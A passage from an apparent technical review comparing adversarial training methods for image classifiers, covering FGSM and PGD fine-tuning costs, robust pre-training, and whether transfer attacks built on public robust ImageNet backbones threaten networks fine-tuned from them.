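Freezing most of the network saves little time with PGD, since every attack still runs through all the layers. On the flowers, fine-tuning the Swin transformer averaged 41 minutes with PGD and 10 with FGSM. When all weights were trained at 8/255, FGSM gave 80.87% clean accuracy and 43.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 80.06% and 43.1% for PGD. AutoAttack used only 1,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied. On the dogs, RoLI's two stages took about 12.5 hours with PGD and 3 with FGSM. Robust accuracy with FGSM was about the same as with PGD at 4/255 and 1.2 points lower at 8/255.

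Zhao and Bagchi's main experiments all start from robust weights. One-step training may be less stable from ordinary weights, because the network then has to learn robustness from nothing, as it does from a random start.

For those, Epsilon-Scheduling saves less computation. Its first 12 epochs need no attacks, which cuts the computation of a 50-epoch run with seven-step PGD by about a fifth. Robust pre-training takes far more computation than any of this, since it means adversarial training on more than a million images. But several groups have published robust weights, so a developer with a standard architecture can skip that step. Training from random weights needs no pre-training, but a run as long as Chin and colleagues' on the birds would take about 19 times as many adversarial epochs as a 50-epoch fine-tuning run.

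### Attacks through a public robust model

Robust ImageNet weights are as public as ordinary ones, so an attacker can also use them to compute perturbations. None of these studies measured how well such perturbations work against networks fine-tuned from those weights, and there are reasons to expect either success or failure.

Robust pre-training makes a backbone's features harder to disrupt within a small perturbation budget. But it gives little reason to expect protection at Chin and colleagues' budget of 0.4, which is more than 25 times the 4/255 typically used to train public robust backbones.

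However, the perturbations that do succeed may transfer better. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, adversarially trained surrogates were much more effective than ordinary ones against adversarially trained targets. A network fine-tuned from a public robust model also shares its starting weights with the attacker's copy. RoLI may increase the risk on datasets close to ImageNet, where the finished network differs little from the public one.

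Adversarial fine-tuning limits the damage from attacks built on the public backbone, since white-box robustness also holds against transferred attacks. The flower network that scores 43.7% under AutoAttack should keep roughly that accuracy, or more, against an attacker who has only the public backbone and a budget of 8/255. Robust pre-training followed by full ordinary fine-tuning offers no such assurance, because its white-box accuracy at that budget can be close to zero. Measuring how vulnerable these networks are would require running the backbone attack on a public robust model and testing it against networks fine-tuned from that model, with networks adversarially trained from random weights as the control.
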